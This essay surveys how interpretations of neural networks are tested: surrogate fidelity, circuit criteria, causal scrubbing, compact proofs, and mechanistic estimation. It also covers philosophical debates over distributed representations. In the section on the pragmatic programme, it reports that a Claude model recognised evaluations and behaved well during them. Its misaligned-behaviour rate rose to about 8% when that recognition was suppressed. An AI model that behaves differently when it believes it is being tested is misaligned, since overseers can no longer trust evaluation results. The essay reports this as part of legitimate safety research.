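One of the oldest tests is to build a simpler model that gives the same outputs as the network. In 1995, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published an algorithm that turns a whole trained network into a decision tree, like those that Singh and colleagues fitted to single neurons in Othello-GPT. The algorithm can generate new inputs and use the network to label them, so it can get as many examples as it needs. Researchers call the simpler model's agreement with the network its fidelity.

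In 2017, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton tried a similar approach on handwritten digits. Their network got 99.2% of the test digits right. A tree trained on the true labels reached about 94.5%, and one trained on the network's outputs reached 96.8%. Training on the outputs worked better because they also contain a probability for each wrong digit. But nothing in the tree corresponds to the network's layers.

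A simple model with high fidelity to a network's predictions can still be much less accurate than the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a weighted sum to the network's predictions. The weighted sum explained 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in the real costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in the real costs, and a weighted sum fitted directly to those costs explained 78%.

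The direct fit is by design the best weighted sum for the costs in the training data, so the comparison with it is less surprising than it looks. The drop from 87% to 67% matters more, because it means that the small part of the network's behaviour that the imitation missed was important for its accuracy.

### Trying new inputs

An imitation may also stop matching the network on unfamiliar inputs. Eshbaugh trained a second network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. A linear imitation had a fidelity of about 0.65 in that range, but only 0.29 for the lowest incomes. For the highest incomes, fidelity was again about 0.65, even though the network had become unreliable there and predicted prices less accurately than the imitation did.

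In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman and colleagues found a related problem with models that keep most of the original network. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, then simplified the vectors that attention compares, either by keeping only a few directions or by replacing each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones. The simplified models closely matched the originals on strings like those in training, but could diverge on strings with new structures or deeper nesting, where the originals often did better.

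Researchers often use the same simplifications to plot and describe activations. Someone who studied only the simplified model could therefore underestimate what the original had learned. Testing both models on new inputs can reveal this, but only if the models differ on those inputs.

### Testing a circuit

A circuit names parts of the network itself, so a researcher can remove everything else and see what still works. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues did this for the GPT-2 Small task described earlier, in which the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They proposed three criteria. Let F be the model's average preference for the right name, M the whole model and C the circuit, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activity:

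- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness:** For every set K of parts of the circuit, removing K has the same result in both, so F(C without K) is close to F(M without K).
- **Minimality:** For every part v of the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K clearly changes F.

A circuit of 26 attention heads preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. This measure of "faithfulness", like the one in the work on arithmetic heuristics, compares only the outputs of the circuit and the model.

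Completeness is harder to satisfy because networks can contain backups. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score of the right name, and part B adds 3 only when A is missing. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's score falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3. Wang and colleagues found such backups in GPT-2 Small.

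A circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test easily. The circuit matched the model well on randomly chosen sets, but a search for the worst sets found large differences between the two.

### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all three tests even if the researcher is wrong about what its parts do. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests the researcher's claims about the parts. The researcher has to state what each part computes and which earlier parts it depends on. These claims imply that some activations are interchangeable, and the test swaps them.

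Suppose the hypothesis is that an attention head tells the rest of the network only whether the subject is singular or plural. For "The keys to the cabinet", its output should then be interchangeable with its output for "The dogs near the trees", since both subjects are plural. The test works as follows:

1. For each part of the network, pick a random input that has the same value of the property that the part supposedly computes.
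2. Build the part's activation from that input, making the same kind of swap in every earlier part that it supposedly depends on.
3. Give parts that supposedly don't matter activations from unrelated inputs.
4. Measure how much of the original performance survives.

If the head also passes on whether the nearest noun is singular, the swap changes that information and performance may fall. Causal abstraction uses swaps that should change the answer in a predictable way, while causal scrubbing mostly uses swaps that should make no difference.

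The simplest version of a popular explanation of induction heads failed this test. Induction heads are attention heads that find what followed the current word the last time it appeared, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. In a small language model, the simplest explanation preserved only about a third of these heads' contribution to performance, while a more detailed one preserved most of it.

Causal scrubbing can still fail to reject a wrong hypothesis. Like other interventions, it can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data, such as "doctor" and "male" in the translation example. Swaps can also help on some inputs and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. And a vague hypothesis allows few swaps. If a part is hypothesized to depend on every detail of the input, no swap is allowed and the part passes automatically.

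### Proofs that an explanation makes shorter

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that also penalises vagueness. If a network has finitely many possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how accurate it is. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with much less computation.

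Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head, no MLP blocks and a residual stream of 32 numbers. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as 47.

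Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The researchers then run the calculation on a particular network's weights, and count its arithmetic operations as the length of the proof. They compared 102 strategies, including these four:

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
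|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also take the worst case for some parts separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second strategy relies on attention computing a weighted average. For the input (7, 50, 21, 9), the proof only needs to check inputs made up of 50, 9 and 7 and inputs made up of 50, 9 and 21, all ending in 9. If the network gets all of these right, it must get the original input right too. This proof is about four million times shorter than running every input and loses less than five points of accuracy.

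The third strategy is even shorter, but its guarantee is weaker because it combines worst cases that may never occur on the same input. The researchers recovered part of the lost accuracy guarantee by using their knowledge of which effects vary little. Without this step, the guarantee would be only 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted each network. Some proofs treated the preference for larger numbers as the only pattern in the attention scores. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks where this was closer to true.

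Small unexplained effects are the main obstacle to testing an explanation by proof. Suppose a network has 100 of them, each adding or subtracting 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1 and almost never change the answer. But a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for a total of 1, so it can't guarantee that the right answer stays ahead. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

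A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because the errors may cancel for no reason that anyone can state briefly. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into these networks, and that they could not make the part about copying much shorter.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can grade explanations from any source, because the proof's guarantee reflects an explanation's accuracy and the proof's length reflects its simplicity. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of such networks, both published with experimental support, gave no useful guarantee.

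The search for shorter proofs also led to an insight about modular addition. Also in 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues wanted to bound the output of the MLP block in a Pizza network without checking every input. They found that the block's neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. This helps explain how simple ReLU neurons can do the trigonometry.

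### Predicting behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their study, is trying to develop such estimates. It aims to predict a network's average behaviour from its weights more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computing.

Sampling is hard to beat. If a researcher runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, however complicated the network is. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* introduces the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimator with the right explanation can always do at least as well. Given the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network, it should achieve

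average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The explanation can be about as long as the network's list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it. To keep it from just stating the answer, the full principle divides each input into two parts and requires the average output given a randomly chosen first part. A short explanation generally can't list the answers for every possible first part.

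The estimator has to be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not defined formally. Roughly, its estimate must never rely on unchecked inputs resembling checked ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked so far, while the explanation so far suggests an average output of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 observed 1s and keeps the estimate of 0 for all other inputs. If the network does output 1 on every input, the explanation has to show why.

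An explanation could be most useful for estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a system fails only when three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing one failure by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the three.

### Results for random networks

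So far, the clearest success is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any input.

The calculation is short for a single neuron, such as ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) with independent inputs that follow the standard bell curve. The weighted sum follows the same curve because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by sampling would require about 340,000 inputs to get a typical error of 0.001.

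After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve, so the method passes a summary of them from layer to layer. The summary contains the averages, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more accuracy, statistics on larger groups. All of these statistics are called cumulants, and those for groups of three or more measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that for any fixed depth the method beats sampling if the layers are wide enough, but the proof covers only polynomial activation functions.

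They also estimated the probability that an output exceeds a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, they kept the relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. For events that rare, sampling did worse than guessing a probability of zero.

Deep networks remain a problem. In 2026, the Center and the company AIcrowd ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for better estimates. AIcrowd gave a network with eight hidden layers as an example. Submissions closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

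Trained networks are even harder to estimate. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method assumes the simplest departures from a bell curve matter most, but training can make particular complicated ones important. In parity, for example, the output depends on a product of features that no statistic on a smaller group of them reveals. The explanation would have to specify which complicated departures to track.

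### Accurate features without an estimate

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard this is even for tiny trained networks. Some of them find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The simplest takes two numbers and has ten parameters. The researchers checked the signs and relative sizes of its weights and predicted its error rate, about one in 13,000, with only a handful of calculations.

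They also measured how much of this explanation was "surprising" by counting the facts about the weights that they had to check because nothing else implied them. The total was about 40 bits, where one bit is a yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false. The Center considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. It believes that this network meets the standard and that a 32-parameter network more or less meets it.

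One test of an explanation is whether it can predict the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling can. Researchers tried this on a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons compute. One, for example, approximately stores the largest number read before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. They used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that was 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to the handmade ones, and small errors in their descriptions added up, so their explanation failed the test.

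In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director expects progress to be difficult, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network.

### Applying the tests to a list of probes

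Suppose a researcher trains 64 probes on the final activation of one of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. Each probe accurately detects one possible answer, such as "the largest number is 50". The tests would produce very different results for this list of probes.

| Test | Result for the 64 probes |
|---|---|
| Imitation | They pass. Choosing the number whose probe says yes nearly always gives the network's answer. |
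| New inputs | They pass if they are also accurate on inputs they were not trained on. |
| Circuit | The list doesn't say which parts of the network to keep. Keeping only the 64 directions may remove nothing, since the stream has just 32 dimensions. |
| Causal scrubbing | Final activations from inputs with the same largest number are interchangeable, so they pass. The list makes no claim about earlier steps that the test could reject. |
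| Proof | Guaranteeing the network's accuracy still requires running every input. |
| Estimation | The list gives no way to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights. |

The explanation "It attends more to larger numbers and copies them" is much shorter than the list, yet it makes the proof millions of times shorter. Adding probes for earlier activations would help with the last two tests only if the researcher also explained how the network computes each layer's values from the previous layer's.

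Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* similarly argues that checking neurons one at a time can't show whether a model is deceptive, because the model's thinking depends on how its parts interact. Breaking a network into simple pieces makes estimation easier only if the pieces are independent or the researcher knows how they depend on each other. If three features are each present on 10% of inputs and are independent, all three occur together on 0.1% of inputs. If they aren't independent, the figure could be anything from 0% to 10%. Even with a perfect probe for each feature, a researcher would have to run all three on the same inputs and count how often the features occur together.

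## What counts as understanding a distributed representation?

People who disagree about what it means to understand a network will also disagree about which tests an explanation must pass. Part of this disagreement goes back to the late 1980s, when philosophers and psychologists argued about whether a network that stores all its information across the same units contains any separate facts to explain.

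### Structured thoughts and separate beliefs

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who defined distributed representations in 1986, thought these representations were compatible with descriptions in terms of concepts and rules. They saw them as a way to implement such descriptions that also provides useful abilities, such as recalling a whole item from part of it. A theorist working at a more abstract level could then take those abilities for granted.

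Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that networks with distributed representations don't explain the structure of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A system of symbols explains this, because both thoughts contain the same symbols in different places. But a network could learn one thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network designed to always learn both may just be implementing a system of symbols, as a computer's circuits implement a program.

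Paul Smolensky's tensor products, which solve the binding problem by multiplying vectors, were partly a reply to this argument. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that a written sentence about John physically contains the word "John", whereas a tensor product doesn't contain the vector for "John" as a separate part. They held that a part that isn't there can't cause anything. A linear probe could still recover "John" from the product, so they wouldn't have accepted a successful probe as evidence of structure. But later layers can recover "John" the same way, and if changing what they recover changes the network's answer as expected, then the representation of "John" seems to be a cause of that answer.

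William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a different problem in 1990. In everyday psychology, a belief is a separate thing that can cause an action by itself. In one of their examples, a butler tells a detective that he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. The detective believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. The detective could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, but may have used only one.

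Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge 16 propositions such as "dogs have fur" true or false. The same 68 connections stored all 16 judgements, and no separate part of the network stood for any one of them. They then trained a second network on the same propositions and a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". Its weights were different throughout, and the two networks shared nothing at the level of units and weights that looked like the belief that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them don't exist.

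This network's output unit is already a kind of linear probe on the four hidden units. A researcher who trained a new probe to detect true propositions would mostly rediscover that unit and learn little about how the network stores the facts.

Andy Clark replied that researchers can find what two networks share by grouping inputs according to how similar their hidden activations are, rather than by comparing units and weights. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had done this for NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. The activations fell into groups for vowels and consonants, with finer groups inside them. Networks trained from different random weights had similar groups, although their individual units had different roles. On this view, two networks can share knowledge because their activations are organised in the same way.

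Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already considered identifying beliefs with patterns of activation. They objected that these patterns are brief, whereas a sleeping person still believes that dogs have fur. Clark's reply partly avoids this problem, because the weights preserve the tendency to form the same groups.

In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel disputed another step in the argument, the assumption that facts stored in the same connections must all affect the output whenever those connections do. They gave a counterexample, but a simpler network also shows how the assumption can fail. It has two inputs, one output and the weights (3, 1). The input (1, 1) gives 3 + 1 = 4, and (1, −1) gives 3 − 1 = 2, so both weights help to store both answers. Changing the weights to (5, −1) raises the second answer to 6 but leaves the first at 4. The second fact therefore makes no difference to the first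 answer, even though the two facts share every connection.

The two facts in this example are separate directions in weight space. Parameter decomposition looks for similar parts in language models. But a network that stores many more facts than it has weights can't keep them all separate in this way, so changing one fact will usually disturb others. We therefore need to check whether each distributed network has separate facts, since we can't tell from its shared units alone.

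### Three levels of description

The psychologist and neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we can understand an information-processing machine at three levels. The table describes the network that adds numbers modulo 113 at each level.

| Level | Question | Answer for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the goal, and why does this strategy achieve it? | Add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113 |
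| Algorithmic | How does the machine represent the input and output, and which steps connect them? | Place each number on several circles and add the angles |
| Implementation | How does a physical machine carry out these steps? | Multiply matrices of learned weights on a chip |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know essentially everything about how a neural network works at the level of implementation. They can record every number in it exactly, repeat any experiment and change any part. But they lack an account of the other two levels.

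A list of probes gives part of an explanation at the algorithmic level. It describes what the network represents at certain points but leaves out the steps of the computation. For example, probes for positions on the circles can't distinguish the Clock method from the Pizza method.

### A processor that neuroscience couldn't explain

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience can get from the lowest level to the others. They applied these methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand completely. It has 3,510 transistors, and the "behaviours" they studied were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

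"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first describes removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The rest affected only one or two games. A researcher might mistake some of these for "Donkey Kong transistors", but no transistor is specific to a game. The games run different programs, and one program probably needed an operation that the others didn't.

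Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They found some, but these transistors have no special role in representing brightness. Other methods, including statistical tests of which regions influence which others, produced plausible patterns but did not explain, as an engineer would, how the processor fetches instructions, decodes them, and moves numbers between a few registers and an arithmetic unit.

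The results for brightness correspond closely to a list of successful probes, and the removals correspond to ablation. The study is therefore a warning that correct findings of both kinds can explain very little together. But a processor differs from a brain or a trained network. Engineers designed it to run any program, so much of what determines its behaviour is in its memory and not in its wiring. Most of Jonas and Kording's methods also start without a hypothesis about the algorithm. If a researcher had thought of an engineer's explanation, they could have confirmed it by swapping an intermediate result between two runs, as in causal abstraction.

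### Understanding the recipe

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording proposed in 2019 that people may understand a neural network better by studying its architecture, the objective it is trained to achieve and the rule that changes its weights than by studying the trained weights. A programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, the network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about a vast number of pictures. They argued that the code is far easier to understand than the weights. They suggested that the brain, too, may be easier to understand through the rules by which it develops and learns.

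By this standard, even a complete list of probes describes the wrong thing, because it describes the results of training, which largely reflect the details of the data.

The training recipe explains some general facts, such as why different networks learn similar features from similar data. But it doesn't let a person work out the result without training the network. Someone who knew every line of the training code for modular addition would still have to examine the trained network to discover that it adds angles on a circle. The objective doesn't determine the method either, since the two networks that drew the same skull did so in different ways.

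### When an activation counts as a representation

Some philosophers have asked a narrower question, which is when a pattern of activity represents a property at all. Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for language models. In the paraphrase by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an activation represents a property Z, such as "the subject is plural", if it meets all of them:

- **Information:** The activation correlates with Z strongly enough for a probe to succeed.
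- **Use:** The model uses this information for its task, so removing it makes the model worse at the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** The activation can be wrong about Z. If a researcher copies the "plural" part of another activation into a sentence with a singular subject, the model becomes more likely to treat the subject as plural.

The third condition comes from an old idea in philosophy, that a representation can be wrong about what it represents. A map can show a coastline incorrectly, which is one reason to say that the map represents it, whereas smoke is a reliable sign of fire but can't misrepresent it. A model makes the same kind of error as the map when an altered activation causes it to write "are" after "the key".

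A list of ordinary probes meets only the first condition. Activations contain nearly all the information in the sentence, so meeting even that condition shows little unless the probe has to be reasonably simple.

The conditions for use and misrepresentation are also separate. The disputed MLP direction in GPT-2 Small seems to meet the misrepresentation condition but not the use condition, because patching along it relied on a dormant pathway.

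Othello-GPT's representation of the board largely meets all three of Harding's conditions, yet researchers still don't have a full account of how the network computes it. These conditions are criteria for calling something a representation, and a network can contain many representations without anyone being able to explain how it computes them.

### Explanations without gaps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a standard for the explanation as a whole. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. An explanation must be about the model itself rather than a larger system of prompts and tools around it, refer to real parts of the model, describe a chain of causes from input to output without unexplained gaps, and be falsifiable.

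They contrast such explanations with ones based on statistical relevance, in which X helps to explain Y whenever

P(Y | X) ≠ P(Y)

Statistical relevance is weaker than causation. It means only that knowing X changes the probability of Y. Temperature is relevant to ice cream sales in this sense, but so is the number of shark attacks. A list of probes shows this kind of relevance, because each probe shows that knowing an activation changes the probability of a property. Adding interventions turns the list into a set of separate causes, but the causal chain still has gaps wherever the list doesn't describe how one property leads to the next.

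Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results also closely match the model's activations at every layer. Olah's transcoder that memorised one input was behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful, because it reached the right outputs through the wrong steps.

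This stricter definition isn't enough on its own, because a complete copy of the network would match the original at every layer and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore connect understanding with compression, meaning a shorter description from which a person can still reproduce or predict the observations. They add that the description must also suit the person using it, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Compact proofs make a similar trade-off between accuracy and length measurable.

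The best explanation depends on its purpose. Somebody who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a much less precise explanation than somebody who has to guarantee its safety. The choice of method also brings in assumptions. Training a sparse autoencoder, for example, relies on the assumptions that features are directions and that few are active at once, so the data alone don't determine the features, though the researcher may believe they do.

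The project also depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. The strong form is the conjecture that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a system like a neural network, given enough time and good tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The weak form would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no explanation could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they call for others to define the conjecture exactly and try to prove or refute it. They write that interpretability researchers should consider changing direction if even the weak form is false.

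Even a network that used only familiar concepts could combine so many of them that nobody could follow the result. A person could then understand every probe on a list without understanding the network.

### What is really there and what works

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that describe a model's real parts. In another tradition, an explanation only has to work. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a scientific theory has to fit what we can observe, and that accepting it doesn't require believing in the unobservable things it mentions. On this view, a "feature" could be a useful way of organising observations, whether or not the network is divided up that way.

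Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (February 2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take a position between the two. They ask which conclusions hold in every explanation that fits the evidence. This identifies what researchers can reliably recover, not what exists. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to make claims more exact. The table shows their example, a language model that refuses some requests.

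| Question | What a good result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Does an activation correlate with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal in the conditions tested | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of attack |
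| For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked for this prompt | The same change would work for other prompts |

A list of probes answers only questions of the first kind. Adding a million more doesn't move it to the next row.

What researchers can recover also depends on what they can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart. The same limit applies to properties that always occur together in the data, like "doctor" and "male" in the earlier translation example.

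### Doubts about taking systems apart

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that the search for mechanisms inside AI models was misguided. They compared large networks to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. They thought both were complex systems whose behaviour can't be reduced to a few simple parts. They also doubted that anyone could describe a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They recommended working from the top down, starting with patterns that span many neurons and correspond to large-scale properties such as honesty.

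Methods of this kind often look for a direction in a layer's activations, so they have much in common with linear probes. Hendrycks and Hiscott's standard is therefore easier for probes to meet than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's. The test is whether a direction helps to monitor or control the whole system, and it doesn't require an account of the underlying neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this worry. They note that low-level explanations may be hard or impossible to turn into higher-level ones, just as it isn't clear that the laws of heat follow from particle physics. But a reduction can succeed without following every part. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by the average effect of its molecules. The reduction clearly succeeded for the modular addition network, where one formula describes dozens of neurons. Nobody knows how much of a large language model can be reduced in this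 way.

### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team now chooses its work. The team starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and picks a "proxy task", an objective test that should show whether it is making progress. It then tries the simplest methods first.

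Their main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

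By this standard, a single direction can succeed, and the value of a list of probes depends on the tasks it helps with. The researchers didn't need to know how Claude recognises a test. But subtracting the direction must have changed little else for the 8% to measure how Claude would behave if it didn't recognise the test. Checking this takes at least some understanding of what the direction does.

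The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent months trying to reduce reconstruction error, but it couldn't tell what a lower error meant unless it reached zero. It learned more from testing a specific prediction, that classifiers built on a few learned features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, and finding that they mostly didn't.

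Critics of the new approach doubt that such tasks lead to understanding. In a discussion of the announcement, one commenter argued that researchers can rarely foresee how an important discovery will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its applications. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measured score. The essay also warns that a tool for putting a model's activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor.

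### The ambitious programme

The DeepMind team didn't claim that others should stop trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's dictionary of features, defended that goal a few days later in the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Part of the case for it is familiar from debugging software. A programmer can often make an error message disappear without knowing what caused it, but the fault may then return in another form. A programmer who knows the cause can tell which other situations will trigger the fault.

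Gao also pointed to progress. In November 2025, Gao and others at OpenAI had trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. The circuits they found for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The sparse models took a lot of compute to train for their ability, so the result shows that some networks can be much easier to analyze, not that existing large models are. Cammarata's more recent work on neurons is a reason for optimism about ordinary models, if its results hold up.

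A complete list of probes would be an early step in this programme, and the later steps may need better concepts as well as more data. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from the idea that training selects circuits much as evolution selects organisms, and tried to work out what the units of selection would be. The essay concludes that the main source of confusion is how to mark off one circuit from the rest of a network, which had looked like a detail. If researchers don't agree on what a computation consists of, they can't easily tell when they have explained all of it.

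### Predicting new thoughts

In October 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, called for a standard based on predicting a model's new thoughts. Such a standard would rule out explanations that only label activity researchers have already seen.

Predicting a model's behavior shows understanding only if the prediction comes from an explanation that is simpler than the model, because anyone with a copy of the weights can predict the model perfectly by running it. A few explanations have met this standard on a small scale, such as those that predicted how "@@" affects Claude's line breaks and which sums Pizza networks get wrong.

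One objection is that there may be no shortcut for predicting what a model will do. For some systems with simple rules, the fastest known way to find out what happens is to carry out every step. If a model's reasoning is like that, people could know exactly how each step works and still be unable to predict where a long chain of reasoning will end. They might still be able to make rougher predictions, such as whether the model will look for a proof or give up.

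People can also predict something without understanding it, or the reverse. Sailors had useful tide tables before Newton explained the tides, and a second neural network might learn to predict the first without making either easier to understand. Evolutionary theory explains a great deal about living things but can't predict which species will exist in a million years. Correctly predicting an unusual case that the explanation picks out, as "@@" was, is therefore better evidence of understanding than making predictions that are only accurate on average.

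A list of probes does poorly on this test because each probe needs an activation as its input, so a researcher has to run the network on a new prompt before applying the probes. Within a single run, a probe trained to detect the rhyme word that Claude has planned could still predict the end of a line before the model writes it, but it would not predict which word the model will plan.
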